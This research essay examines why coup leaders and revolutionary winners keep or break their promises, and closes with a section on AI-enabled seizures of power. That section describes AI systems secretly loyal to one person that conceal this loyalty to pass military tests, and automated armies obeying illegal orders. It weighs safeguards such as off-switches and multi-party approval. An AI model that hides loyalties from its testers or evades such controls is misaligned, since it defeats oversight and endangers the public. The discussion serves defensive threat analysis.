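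This explanation covers more cases than Levitsky and Way's, because it doesn't require the rebels to remake society. Uganda fits it fairly well. Several of Museveni's wartime commanders held senior posts for decades, and the army never overthrew him. But he stayed in office past every limit on his tenure, and commanders who were doing well under him had little reason to object. Kizza Besigye, his doctor during the war, objected and ran against him in 2001. Besigye lost, and the authorities have arrested him many times since. Sharing power among the winners can therefore make it harder for the public to hold them to a promise to leave.

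Abolishing the army avoids the problem of who controls it, but hardly any winners have tried this. Haiti's president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, disbanded the army in 1995, after an international force had restored him to office. In 2004 rebels who included former soldiers helped drive him out again. Costa Rica already had functioning parties and elections, which may explain more of its later stability than abolishing the army does.

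### Dates, recipients and bars on standing

A fixed handover date makes a broken promise obvious but gives nobody the power to respond. In 2019, Sudan's army and civilian opposition agreed to a 39-month transition ending in elections. A general would head the ruling council first, then a civilian. In October 2021, shortly before the civilian was due to take over, the army arrested the civilian leaders and took full control.

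Meng and colleagues use Sudan to illustrate what they call a Catch-22. A government with weak institutions most needs a way to make its promises believable, but a promise to hand authority to a weak institution is worth little. Sudan's agreement named the people who would receive power, but those people couldn't stop the generals from changing their minds. In Costa Rica, Otilio Ulate had no troops either, but Figueres could not easily disown a man in whose name he had gone to war.

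Some juntas also promise that their members will not stand for election. This should make them less tempted to rig the vote, and it is harder to fake than a promised date, because a leader who secretly plans to run will have to publicly lift the ban. Mauritania's junta of 2005 kept this promise, and a civilian won the presidency in 2007. But General Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, who had belonged to that junta, overthrew him the following year, resigned from the army and won the election of 2009. Niger's junta of 2010 also barred its own members from running, and it handed power to an elected civilian in 2011.

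In Guinea, the junta's 2021 charter barred Mamady Doumbouya from the next election. A new constitution in 2025 dropped the bar, and he ran and won. Researchers do not seem to have counted how often such bars hold. Even if they hold fairly often, that might be because leaders who already intend to leave office are the most willing to accept them.

### Parties, councils and deputies

Most dictatorships have a party, a parliament and a constitution, so simply having them cannot explain why some rulers keep their bargains. Meng reports in *Constraining Dictatorship* that between 1946 and 2008 autocracies had a ruling party 87 percent of the time, a legislature 85 percent of the time and a constitution 93 percent of the time. Yet 44 percent of their leadership changes were not peaceful.

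After independence, Guinea and Tanzania each had a single party, an assembly that met regularly and elections on schedule. But Guinea's president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, left the post of defence minister empty for more than half his time in office and moved ministers out of it quickly when he did fill it. Guinea's constitution had no term limits or clear rules of succession. When he died in 1984, the army seized power and dissolved both the party and the assembly. In Tanzania, Julius Nyerere regularly gave the vice-presidency and the defence ministry to other senior politicians, and the constitution came to include term limits and an order of succession. He retired in 1985, and his party is still in power.

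The contrast fits Meng's argument that institutions restrain a leader only if they strengthen potential challengers. The rest of the elite can rally around a vice-president with his own staff, budget and followers if the president cheats them. This is close to Myerson's argument about a council that can depose the ruler. The Soviet Central Committee acted as such a council in 1964, when it removed Nikita Khrushchev and let him retire on a pension.

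Magaloni argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that party regimes outlast military ones because they are better at making power-sharing bargains believable. *Dominant Party Rule, Elections, and Cabinet Instability in African Autocracies* argues that party leaders are less free than personalist rulers to dismiss ministers, because dismissing too many would lead other party members to conclude that years of loyal service would not earn them real power.

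Succession rules apply the same idea to a leader's death or retirement. In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) found that peaceful transitions in African autocracies were more likely where the constitution named the vice-president as successor. A vice-president has resources that deter rivals from challenging the rule, but naming a successor who had no power base did not help.

Under a rule Cameroon adopted in 2026, the vice-president automatically succeeds the president. This seems unlikely to restrain anyone, because, as Tardzenyuy points out, the president appoints the vice-president and can dismiss him. South Sudan's rules formally give more protection. Pospisil (2026) writes in *South Sudan has never had an election to hand over presidential power* that the first vice-president fills a vacant presidency until the president's party names a replacement, which it must do within 48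 hours. But President Salva Kiir's government put the first vice-president, Riek Machar, under house arrest in March 2025. Machar had led the other side in the civil war.

Naming a powerful successor is also risky for the ruler, who may come to fear him. *Last Step to the Throne* uses a formal model to suggest that a fixed order of succession can make conflict between the two more likely, because the ruler cannot choose someone less threatening.

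These arrangements protect promises among the elite but may do nothing for voters. When Tanzania's president died in 2021, the vice-president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, took over within two days, as the constitution required. In the October 2025 election, the authorities kept her main opponents off the ballot, and officials announced that she had won about 98 percent of the vote.

### Mexico's ban on re-election

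Mexico's ban on presidential re-election failed twice before it worked. Porfirio Díaz rebelled in 1876 under the slogan "no re-election" and left office after one term. He returned four years later, got the ban removed and ruled until 1911. The revolutionaries who overthrew him put a new ban in the 1917 constitution. Ten years later, allies of a former president, Álvaro Obregón, amended it so he could run again. Obregón won in 1928, but a Catholic militant shot him dead before he took office.

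The outgoing president, Plutarco Elías Calles, had reason to be careful because some of Obregón's supporters suspected him of the murder, and many of them commanded troops. Calles announced that he would not stay on, and in 1929 he founded a party that brought the country's generals and regional bosses together. In 1933 Congress restored a complete ban on presidential re-election. Meng describes the bargain that emerged, in which each president served one six-year term, never ran again and chose his successor.

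Calles meant to keep his influence, and he dominated the next three presidents from behind the scenes. *In the Shadows of Great Men*, by Jiang, Xi and Xie, argues that ageing leaders who try to manage their succession often restrain the next ruler, but only for a while. Calles lost his hold in 1936, when President Lázaro Cárdenas had soldiers put him on a plane to the United States. Cárdenas could perhaps have held on to power as Díaz had, but he left office when his term ended in 1940.

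By then many powerful people benefited from the rule. A minister aged 45 could expect the presidency to open up two or three times before he was too old, whereas under Díaz he might have waited thirty years for one opening. If he lost, he could wait six years and try again, which was safer than starting a revolt. Any president who tried to stay would have taken that chance away from every ambitious politician in the party. Around 1951 supporters of President Miguel Alemán suggested keeping him in office, but senior figures, including Cárdenas, opposed the idea and it went no further.

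The ban also helped sitting presidents. The 1933 reform barred members of Congress from serving consecutive terms, so they depended on the party for their next job and had little reason to defy its leader. A retiring president could usually expect his chosen successor to leave him in peace. Meng and colleagues credit the arrangement with ending violent struggles over the succession.

The people who wrote Mexico's ban on presidential re-election were long dead by 2000, when the ruling party lost the presidency after 71 years. Nobody in the party had the same reason to defend the revolution's other promise, effective suffrage, as they had to defend the ban.

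### An organised public

Dahl and Gleditsch tested whether coups turn out differently when a mass movement is demanding change. They defined a mass movement as a mainly nonviolent campaign to change the regime with more than 1,000 participants. They used data on all countries from 1950 to 2019 and measured changes in each country's democracy score on the Polity scale, which Bermeo also used. They used exact dates wherever possible, to avoid crediting a movement with a reform that came before it. They also assumed that the effects of coups and protests halve every two years.

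Adding up their estimates gives the following changes in the democracy score in the year of the events.

| Situation | Countries not yet democratic | All countries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coup, no mass movement | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Mass movement, no coup | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Successful coup and mass movement | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| Failed coup and mass movement | +2.3 | +2.2 |

A successful coup without a mass movement lowered the score by about 2 points over four years. When a mass movement accompanied the coup, the score tended to rise in countries that were not yet democratic. When the sample also included democracies, the movement did little more than offset the harm from the coup.

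The largest effect, a rise of about 6 points over four years, followed failed coups with mass movements. Those plotters never took power, so the rise is not evidence of whether winners keep promises. The figure may also be too high, since Powell, Chacha and Smith examined Africa's democratic transitions after failed coups case by case and were more pessimistic.

Dahl and Gleditsch suggest that a new ruler who faces both rivals in the army and crowds in the street may find reform safer than repression, because soldiers might refuse to shoot. He may also be concerned about his safety after leaving office. They cite figures from the political scientist Michael Miller showing that 2 percent of leaders who leave office by regular means are in prison or dead by violence within a year, compared with 37 percent of those forced out irregularly.

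Their results concern democracy in general and do not record what each coup leader had promised. They also apply mainly to movements that were already active. Dahl and Gleditsch found only three cases in which a movement first appeared after a coup but in the same calendar year. A junta that takes over a country with no active movement may therefore have less to fear from the public, even if the public is unsympathetic. Surveys reported in the Journal of Democracy found that 66 percent of Africans reject military rule and 80 percent reject one-man rule, but such opinions can restrain a government only if people have organisations.

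Crowds can also help those seizing power. Zimbabwe's generals encouraged demonstrations against President Robert Mugabe in 2017, then kept his party in office without him. Egypt is Elischer's best example of civil society forcing an army out. The army there gave way to an elected president in 2012, but overthrew him a year later, after millions of people had marched against him.

More recent evidence from Africa is discouraging. *Towards Praetorian-led Electoral Authoritarianism* (Elischer 2026) draws on fieldwork in Chad, Mali, Burkina Faso, Guinea, Niger and Gabon. It concludes that organised civil society has no effective leverage over these juntas, and that the main threat to their hold on power comes from their own armies.

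### Outside pressure

Elischer and Hoyle's finding that aid made no difference seems to contradict Goemans and Marinov's finding that countries dependent on Western aid were more likely to hold elections after coups in the 1990s. The findings differ partly because the researchers counted different outcomes. If a junta's leader gives in to donors, holds an election and wins it by controlling the state, Goemans and Marinov can count the election, while Elischer and Hoyle count a junta that stayed in power. Aid may well push juntas into holding elections without making them give up power.

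With only 12 cases, Elischer and Hoyle could easily have missed a moderate effect. Goemans and Marinov had more cases, but their main result only covers the period up to 2001, before juntas had as many other sources of money as they do now. Elischer now finds that foreign governments have no effective leverage over the six African juntas either.

Neighbouring states that can send troops have more power to enforce a promise than donors do. Yahya Jammeh, who had taken power in the Gambia in 1994, unexpectedly lost an election in 2016 and refused to leave office. Dahl and Gleditsch recount that his refusal set off popular protest, and that he went into exile after troops from the West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, entered the country. A public deadline, an organised public and outside force combined to remove him. ECOWAS also threatened to intervene in Niger in 2023 but did not, and Niger,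 Mali and Burkina Faso left the bloc in January 2025.

### Weakness as a hidden cause

Weak rulers are more likely to accept limits on their power, and they are also easier to remove. Institutions that limit power might therefore be correlated with kept promises without causing them. Suppose there are 100 juntas, half of them weak, and all have promised to leave by a set date. Eighty percent of the weak juntas and 20 percent of the strong ones accept formal limits. The limits have no effect, so 70 percent of the weak juntas and 20 percent of the strong ones leave on time with or without them. Of the 50 juntas with limits, 40 are weak and 10 are strong, so 30 leave on time. Of the 50 without limits, 15 do. The limits would appear to double the chance of a kept promise.

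Meng's model in *Accessing the State* implies that leaders bind themselves by sharing power when they come to power especially weak, because the immediate danger of a coup outweighs any regret they may have later. Cameroon's first president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, had little support of his own and shared power, while Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire had led a mass independence movement and did not need to.

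Meng compares weak leaders with one another, using data on 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, and finds that those who accepted limits faced fewer coup attempts than those who did not. This suggests that the limits had some effect of their own, although leaders who accepted them may have differed in other ways, such as having more trustworthy colleagues. The leaders who accepted limits also stayed in office longer, so limits that make a ruler's promises to his colleagues believable can help him avoid leaving office.

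A ruler's initial weakness does not fully explain why limits on his power last, because some rulers keep them after becoming strong. Museveni discarded the limits in Uganda once he was able to, but Mexico's presidents kept theirs even at the height of their power, because by then the rest of the party had a stake in those limits and the means to defend them.

Weakness might also explain why some kinds of coup turn out better than others. Albrecht and Koehler find that coups by top commanders rarely open the way to democracy, while successful coups by lower-ranking officers can bring down the whole regime and make democracy possible. Portugal's captains fit this pattern, perhaps because junior officers struggle to control the rest of the army. But the colonels and captains who now rule Mali, Burkina Faso and Guinea show that such coups don't always lead to democracy.

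The evidence on mass movements is stronger. Dahl and Gleditsch compare successful coups with and without a movement. Any coup suggests that the old government was weak, so that weakness is less likely to explain the difference between the two groups. The evidence on aid is stronger for a similar reason. Many countries also depended on aid during the Cold War, but this dependence was associated with elections only after donors began to use it as leverage.

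The table ranks the features by how strong the evidence is that they help in their own right.

| Feature | Promise it protects | Evidence | Could weakness explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised public | To leave; about rules | Worldwide data and cases, but little effect on recent African juntas | Only partly |
| Party or posts that give other leaders real power | To share power | Data from 46 African countries, and cases | Only partly, but it also helps rulers stay |
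| Succession rule that names a powerful deputy | To share power | Data on African autocracies | Possibly |
| Outside pressure | To hold an election | Aid data from the 1990s; no effect in 12 close comparisons | Only partly |
| Armed force divided or abolished | To leave; to share power | Cases that point both ways | Largely |
| Bar on coup leaders standing | To leave | A handful of cases | Possibly |
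| Fixed date and named recipient | To leave | Some successes, many missed dates | Largely |

Divided armed force ranks low even though Elischer and Hoyle found that the army's attitude best predicted whether a junta would withdraw. A junta without the army's support is weak by definition, so the effect of divided force can't be separated from the effect of the junta's weakness. This matters little for predicting whether a particular junta will leave, but it matters more for drafting a peace agreement. Drafters can write a divided command into the text, but they can't make the commanders hold each other to the promise instead of fighting over the capital.

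## Experiments on how power changes people

If a country could find honest founders and rely on them to stay honest, it would have less need for a divided army or a ban on re-election. Whether this is possible depends on why people in power break their word. Power may change the people who hold it, dishonest people may be more likely to seek it, or the rewards for breaking a promise may be large enough to tempt almost anyone.

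Historical cases rarely separate these explanations, because control of a country isn't assigned at random. Experimenters can randomly assign small amounts of power. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) describes a leader who weighs what he would gain by breaking a social norm against how bad he would feel about it. Suppose he would gain 50 points but feel guilt worth 60, so he obeys the norm. If power changes people, his guilt might fall to 40 once he is in charge, and he would break it. If the wrong people seek power, the person who becomes leader never felt more than 40. If incentives are to blame, the leader still feels guilt worth 60, but his new position lets him gain 150.

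### Leaders with more followers and more choices

In their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues randomly chose 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders and made the rest followers. Each leader had either one follower or three, and made one anonymous decision about how much everyone in the group would be paid. The leader could accept a default division, give up a little so that followers got more, or take an extra 50 points and reduce the followers' total by 60. Some leaders could also take an extra 150 points and reduce the followers' total by 180. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose a selfish option.

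| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Incentives can easily explain why the fourth option made a difference, since it offered three times as much extra money. They explain the effect of additional followers less well, because a leader with three followers still gained only 50 points from the milder selfish option. But each follower then lost 20 points instead of 60, so leaders may have felt less guilty because they did less harm to any one person. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and compare it to leaders taking a small amount from each of many taxpayers. They suggest a better test, in which a leader's options towards one follower stay the same while the leader gains more followers and options elsewhere. If the first follower then received less, that would be better evidence that power itself had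 changed the leader.

Their second experiment included something closer to a founding commitment. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said which option a responsible leader should choose. Only 3 percent picked the selfish one, and the researchers announced the result to everyone. Each of the 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions, starting with one follower and three options. The researchers gave 72 of them two more followers after the fifth decision and a fourth, very selfish option after the tenth.

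Most leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option. Among those whose power later increased, only 13 of 67 (19 percent) kept to that standard throughout the last ten decisions, compared with 44 of the 94 (47 percent) whose power stayed the same. Extra power therefore made a large difference, but more than half of the leaders who got none, and who controlled only one other student's pay, also broke their own standard at least once.

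The timing suggests that the temptation of a fourth option mattered more than the number of followers. For leaders whose power grew, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was 20 percent at the start, 25 percent after they got more followers and 39 percent after they got the fourth option. The first increase could have been due to chance, but the second was clear. For the other leaders, the figure stayed between 13 and 15 percent. In the first experiment, however, extra followers and an extra option mattered about equally.

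Leaders who scored higher on a personality measure of honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but they were not noticeably better at resisting the effect of more power. The effect of more power was over twice as strong in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone.

The students had said what a responsible leader should do, but had not promised anyone anything. Some of them might have felt more bound by a promise to a particular person. But a coalition's promises often begin similarly, as statements about how the country should be governed, made by people who do not yet govern it.

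### When morality is part of a person's self-image

Other researchers have found that power makes some people less selfish. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, measured moral identity, which is how important traits such as being caring, fair and generous are to a person's sense of self. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes their experiment with 102 undergraduates. Some wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a pool of 500 that they believed they shared with others. Taking more improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too much, nobody could win.

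Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. DeCelles and colleagues also surveyed 173 working adults. Assertive people were more likely than passive ones to say they had cheated their employer in the past week if they had a weak moral identity, and less likely if they had a strong one. DeCelles and colleagues argue that feeling powerful makes people with a strong moral identity more aware of how their actions affect others, and people with a weak one less aware.

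If this is true, choosing the right founders would help a great deal. But the evidence is weaker than that from Bendahan and colleagues, who gave leaders real control over other people's pay. The undergraduates only remembered having power, and 102 people is a small sample for showing that power has opposite effects on two kinds of people. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because honesty and moral identity are different traits. It would also be hard to judge a coup leader's moral identity, because the trait is measured by asking people to describe themselves, and a plotter who wants allies has good reason to call himself fair and caring.

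### Findings that did not replicate

Many experiments on power use writing exercises like the one in DeCelles and colleagues' study, and some of the best-known results have not held up when repeated. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to recall having power and then draw a letter E on their foreheads. These people more often drew it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, which suggested that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Many Labs 3, a large project, found no such effect, according to FORRT's replication atlas entry *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated the experiment in person and online and got mixed results that were, overall, compatible with no effect.

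Lammers, Dubois, Galinsky and colleagues replied in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017) that the exercise's effect depends on how easily people can recall an episode of power. That may be true, but standard exercises sometimes fail to make people feel noticeably more powerful in the first place, as in the first two of three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*

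Success does not seem to make people dishonest either. An Israeli experiment found that people who won a competition were more likely to cheat afterwards, but two much larger experiments did not, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Paul Piff and colleagues reported in 2012 that people of higher social class behaved less ethically, based partly on evidence that drivers of expensive cars more often cut off other road users. Bendahan and colleagues cited this work as a reason to expect power to corrupt, although class is not the same as power. Jung and colleagues (2023) repeated Piff's field studies in *Social status and unethical behavior* and found no such relationship. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that higher-class people are slightly more generous and cooperative on average.

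*Power Increases Hypocrisy*, a 2010 paper by Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Galinsky, is particularly relevant to broken promises if it is sound. Stapel later admitted to inventing data for many other papers, but *Notes on the Psychology of Power* mentions Lammers's statement that the investigating committee cleared this one. In its first experiment, powerful people condemned cheating more strongly than powerless people did, but also cheated more. In the last of its five studies, people with illegitimate power judged themselves more harshly than they judged others. That finding may not apply to coup leaders, since nearly all of them publicly justify what they have done.

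### Larger collections of studies

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by Tyler Sabey, pools 813 samples totalling 269,534 people, which gives a more reliable picture than any single experiment but can't correct every flaw in the experiments. It supports the theory that power makes people pay more attention to rewards, feel better and act with less inhibition, and it finds that power affects behaviour mainly through emotion. *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), a summary from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Sabey's university, adds that power amplifies traits that leaders already have. The theory does not by itself predict that rulers will break their promises, because an uninhibited ruler could cancel an election or hold one against the advice of nervous colleagues.

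*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) looked more directly at whether people treat others well. It combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found no clear average effect of feeling powerful on helping, giving or cooperating. Experiments that gave people a powerful role showed no clear average effect either, so unreliable writing exercises cannot fully explain the result.

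The effect of power did depend on whether other people could see the behaviour. Powerful people were more generous than powerless ones, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, when others could see what they did. They seemed to be less generous when others could not, by about a third of a standard deviation, though this difference could be due to chance. These two estimates rest on only 23 results. The data may also contain errors, because more than a dozen entries in Zhu and colleagues' table of studies list a negative effect with an entirely positive uncertainty range.

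Hoeft and Mill (2024) also found in *Abuse of power* that being observed can restrain powerful people. In their experiment, group members decided how much to pay into a common fund, and one member could punish the others. Punishers often used this power for their own gain, even when they had little, and those with more power abused it more as time went on. Making contributions visible reduced the abuse, but only when the punisher had a lot of power.

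Power may also change the people subject to it. In *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* (2025), Hoeft, Mill and Vostroknutov randomly exposed powerless group members to a punisher who contributed little while forcing others to contribute more. These members came to regard such behaviour as less inappropriate than other participants did. The experiment had more than 280 participants (University of Mannheim, 2025). Weingast and Fearon argue that citizens can enforce rules if they agree on what counts as a violation. If people get used to violations, a ruler who breaks small promises first may meet less resistance when he breaks a large one.

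### Who seeks power

Random appointment makes the groups in these experiments comparable, but real rulers have usually worked hard to win power, and coup leaders have risked their lives for it. In 2007 the psychologists Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland published a test of who volunteers for a prison study. They placed two nearly identical advertisements for student participants, one for a psychological study and the other for "a psychological study of prison life". People who answered the second were, on average, more aggressive, narcissistic and drawn to dominance, and less empathetic. They did not know whether they would be guards or prisoners, so the prison setting rather than the chance of power may have attracted them.

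Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, measured people's personalities before they started their careers and their power at work about 14 years later. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had gained no more power than others. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that their aggressiveness helped them, but their lack of generosity towards colleagues cancelled out the advantage. Cameron Anderson cautioned that the findings don't directly apply to electoral politics, though alliances matter there too. A coup leader also needs allies, but unlike the people in the study, he can use violence against those who oppose him.

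Kim and Guinote's *Cheating at the Top* (2021) is more pessimistic. Across five studies with 1,366 people, a dominant personality predicted dishonesty more consistently than power did, and dominant people were overrepresented in powerful positions. Kim and Guinote suggest that powerful people may often be dishonest because of who seeks power, rather than because power changes them. Their findings are compatible with Anderson's if the dominant people who rise are also good at keeping allies. But their evidence on real occupations cannot easily show whether dominance or power came first, since years in charge might make a person more dominant.

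Selection and change may also reinforce each other if power most changes the people who are most eager to rule. Mead and colleagues (2018) proposed that power would increase people's sense of entitlement, especially in people with high testosterone. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes the result as power having its worst effects on those who want it most, although testosterone is only a rough guide to ambition.

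### From students to rulers

Leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment earned $59 on average and $98 at most. Their average age was 21, they held power for less than a morning, and their decisions put them in no danger. A ruler may hold power for decades and face prison or death if he loses it. He also has colleagues who flatter him, threaten him and have plans of their own, while the followers in these games could do nothing. All three explanations could be stronger or weaker for rulers than for people in a laboratory, and the experiments cannot show how much each contributed to any broken promise in history.

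Bad people seeking power cannot be the whole explanation for broken commitments, because Bendahan and colleagues chose their leaders at random and most of those given more power still broke a standard they had endorsed. Agreeing on good principles before anyone takes power is not enough either, since the students had done so and knew that nearly everyone else agreed. But power does not corrupt everyone. A minority of leaders kept to their standard even when they could take much more, and across many experiments powerful people were about as generous as others. The honesty test would be of limited use for identifying that minority when choosing founders, because it mainly predicted how leaders behaved at the start, before their power grew.

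## Whether the record applies to power seized with AI

Every ruler in the historical record needed other people to carry out his orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers in the KGB's special units refused to attack through the crowd outside, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start. The plotters would not have needed those officers if machines had been doing the soldiers' work.

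In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar say they think advanced AI could end this dependence. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers. Nobody has yet taken over a country this way, so their argument is based on what such systems could do.

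### How a leader could do without people

Leaders of governments, armies and AI companies could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. A head of state who commands the armed forces can reasonably ask that military robots follow his orders. If the designers never settle what the robots should do when those orders are illegal, the robots may obey them. Officials who fear a rival country could rush the decision. Forethought adds that a partly automated army might be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

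AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced his researchers with obedient systems. He could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including those that design weapons for the army. The army would test what it bought, but the systems could hide their loyalty to pass the tests. By 2025, researchers had built models that hid their aims until they could act on them, although Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to detect at the time.

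Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI systems. They might use these systems to hack an automated army, or to design and build weapons in factories with no human workers who could report the plot.

In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar warned that power could also become concentrated gradually, without a deliberate takeover. In that case there might be no takeover statement or founding commitment to judge. The closest precedents would be the presidents who escaped term limits by changing the rules.

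### Promises among the winners

A leader will probably still need engineers, officers or officials until he takes power, so the record should apply fairly directly to the promises he makes them. Afterwards he may not need anyone, and Forethought expects that he could replace even his closest allies.

In Myerson's example, the leader has to pay his captains 75 of the 90 that the state yields each year. If machines could do their fighting for 10, he would keep 80 instead of 15, and the captains could no longer punish him by deserting. Even if he still needed them in a crisis, he might never face one. If supporters can punish a leader only by deserting him, he can credibly promise them less the more rarely he is challenged, and nothing if no challenger ever comes. A council that could depose him would still restrain him, but only if the machines obeyed the council.

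A leader who needs no allies also has less reason to purge them. In the earlier example of Sudduth's model, the allies' chance of a successful coup would have recovered to 50 percent, so without a purge the dictator had to offer them 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the prize. If automation cuts that chance to 5 percent, he has to offer only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and a purge can gain him at most that much. His allies might keep their titles and houses for decades but have no say in whether he holds the election they all promised. A researcher who counted purges would find none and might conclude that the group was sharing power.

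The transition to automation could be more dangerous for the leader. In the same example, a coup just after the takeover was worth 0.16 to the allies. If they can see that automation will soon leave them with 0.04, they do better to attempt a coup immediately. The leader cannot reassure them with a promise, because he will have no reason to keep it. He therefore has a reason to deceive his allies as well as the public. He can hide how quickly he is replacing the allies, or give them systems that appear to obey the whole group but secretly obey only him.

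Control shared by a small group would also be fragile. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, three people can keep one another safe only until one of them has more power than the other two combined. A general might need years to gain that advantage, whereas the head of an AI project might gain it by keeping one new model to himself.

### Promises to the public

Citizens can enforce promises partly because governments need their work, taxes and military service. Forethought compares a state funded by AI revenue to one funded by oil, whose rulers have less reason to care whether citizens prosper. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's findings on oil and foreign aid partly support this. But even oil states need human soldiers and police, so a fully automated state would be a more extreme case than any in their data.

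Whether rulers will keep their policy promises might be harder to predict than in the past. Castro's land reform gave peasants a reason to defend his government, but a ruler with an automated army would gain no such protection by sharing wealth. Toro and Pfaff describe supporters who joined a movement because of its programme and would desert a leader who dropped it, but their desertion would no longer threaten him. He would also give up much less by sharing, because a vast automated economy could make everyone comfortable without noticeably reducing his own share. Whether he kept such a promise would therefore depend mostly on what he wanted.

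A government with capable AI would lose some excuses for missing an election. It could hardly cite a lack of money and equipment, as Guinea-Bissau's junta did. But leaving office could become more frightening. Today, a retiring ruler's successor needs allies and officials, some of whom may protect the old ruler. A ruler who handed over an obedient automated army would be at the mercy of whoever received it. Even someone who had sincerely promised to leave might hesitate, unless he first divided control of the army.

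### Replacements for the old restraints

Forethought proposes safeguards that resemble many of the institutions linked to kept promises. The last row of the table applies the same idea to deadlines.

| Restraint on past rulers | Possible counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and officials who can refuse | Systems that refuse illegal orders; only human soldiers may use force against citizens | The ruler may retrain the systems or change the law |
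| Armed force under several commanders | Weapons that answer to different officers and come from different suppliers | The suppliers may all rely on one AI project |
| Colleagues who can block or remove the ruler | Orders that need several people's approval; an off-switch | The ruler may choose the people who hold these powers |
| Organised public | Wide access to capable AI; published rules for how government systems behave | People may discover an abuse and be unable to stop it |
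| Foreign pressure | Advanced AI projects in several countries | One country may get too far ahead |
| Promised date for leaving | Systems that stop obeying the ruler on that date | Others must be able to check that they will |

An army could divide control of automated weapons in two ways. It could put small groups of weapons under separate officers, so that a general could use a large force only through human subordinates. Or it could let the weapons act as one force but require several people to approve each major order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. The first arrangement risks fighting among the commanders, which ruined Afghanistan's Peshawar Accord. The second resembles the 1973 agreement among Chile's commanders to decide unanimously, which Pinochet pressed the others to abandon. Software could make such a rule harder to abandon, because the weapons would not move without every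 approval, but it could not stop a ruler from threatening the people who give those approvals.

An off-switch would give the people holding it something like the power of Myerson's strong court. Forethought suggests building it in directly, so that it does not depend on the AI's training working as intended. The people holding it would need protection, and an enemy who captured the switch could disarm the country.

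Shared access would reduce one person's advantage, but it could also give more people dangerous capabilities. Forethought recommends releasing most general strategic capabilities to the public and limiting military ones to several government bodies that watch one another. Hadshar likewise told Qureshi that several branches of government should have the best systems. Some people who worry about AI, however, fear that many people with AI able to invent new weapons would be more dangerous than one person with a monopoly. Their argument depends on how that one person would behave and whether defences could keep up with the weapons.

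Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. It hopes that people who would lose from their removal would resist, and that leaders will accept limits now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. The record supports the hope of resistance only where the people who would lose have power of their own. Mexico's ambitious politicians could defend the ban on re-election, but Uganda's parliament, dominated by Museveni's allies, removed one limit after another.

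### Would an unthreatened ruler improve?

Some writers on AI argue that a ruler with absolute, secure power would probably treat people well. In their view, past rulers were cruel mainly because they had rivals, feared death if they lost power, needed other people's labour or land, and got bad information from frightened subordinates. A ruler with a loyal and extremely capable AI would have none of these problems. They think most people wish others more good than harm, so a ruler who could make everyone prosperous while giving up almost nothing would probably do so. He would also have centuries to reflect, with an honest adviser to correct his mistakes.

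Two historical cases offer some support for the claim about fear. In 43 BC, the future emperor Augustus and two allies published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. After he defeated his last serious rival, he ruled Rome for more than forty years with far less bloodshed. Francisco Franco's government executed tens of thousands of people in the years after it won Spain's civil war in 1939, but executions were much rarer by the 1950s.

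But neither man gave up power. In 27 BC Augustus announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and people, but he kept control of the provinces where most of the legions were stationed. Franco ruled until he died in 1975. Security may make a ruler less violent without making him more willing to leave. A kind ruler who believes he governs well may even see his success as a reason to break a promise to hold elections.

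Other rulers became more violent after they had beaten their rivals. Stalin had defeated his main opponents within the party by its Congress of Victors in 1934, and the mass executions followed three years later. Defenders of the optimistic view can answer that he still feared invasion and conspiracy. He did, but every past ruler had something to fear. If any remaining fear is enough to explain cruelty, no historical case can count against the theory, so history cannot give it much support.

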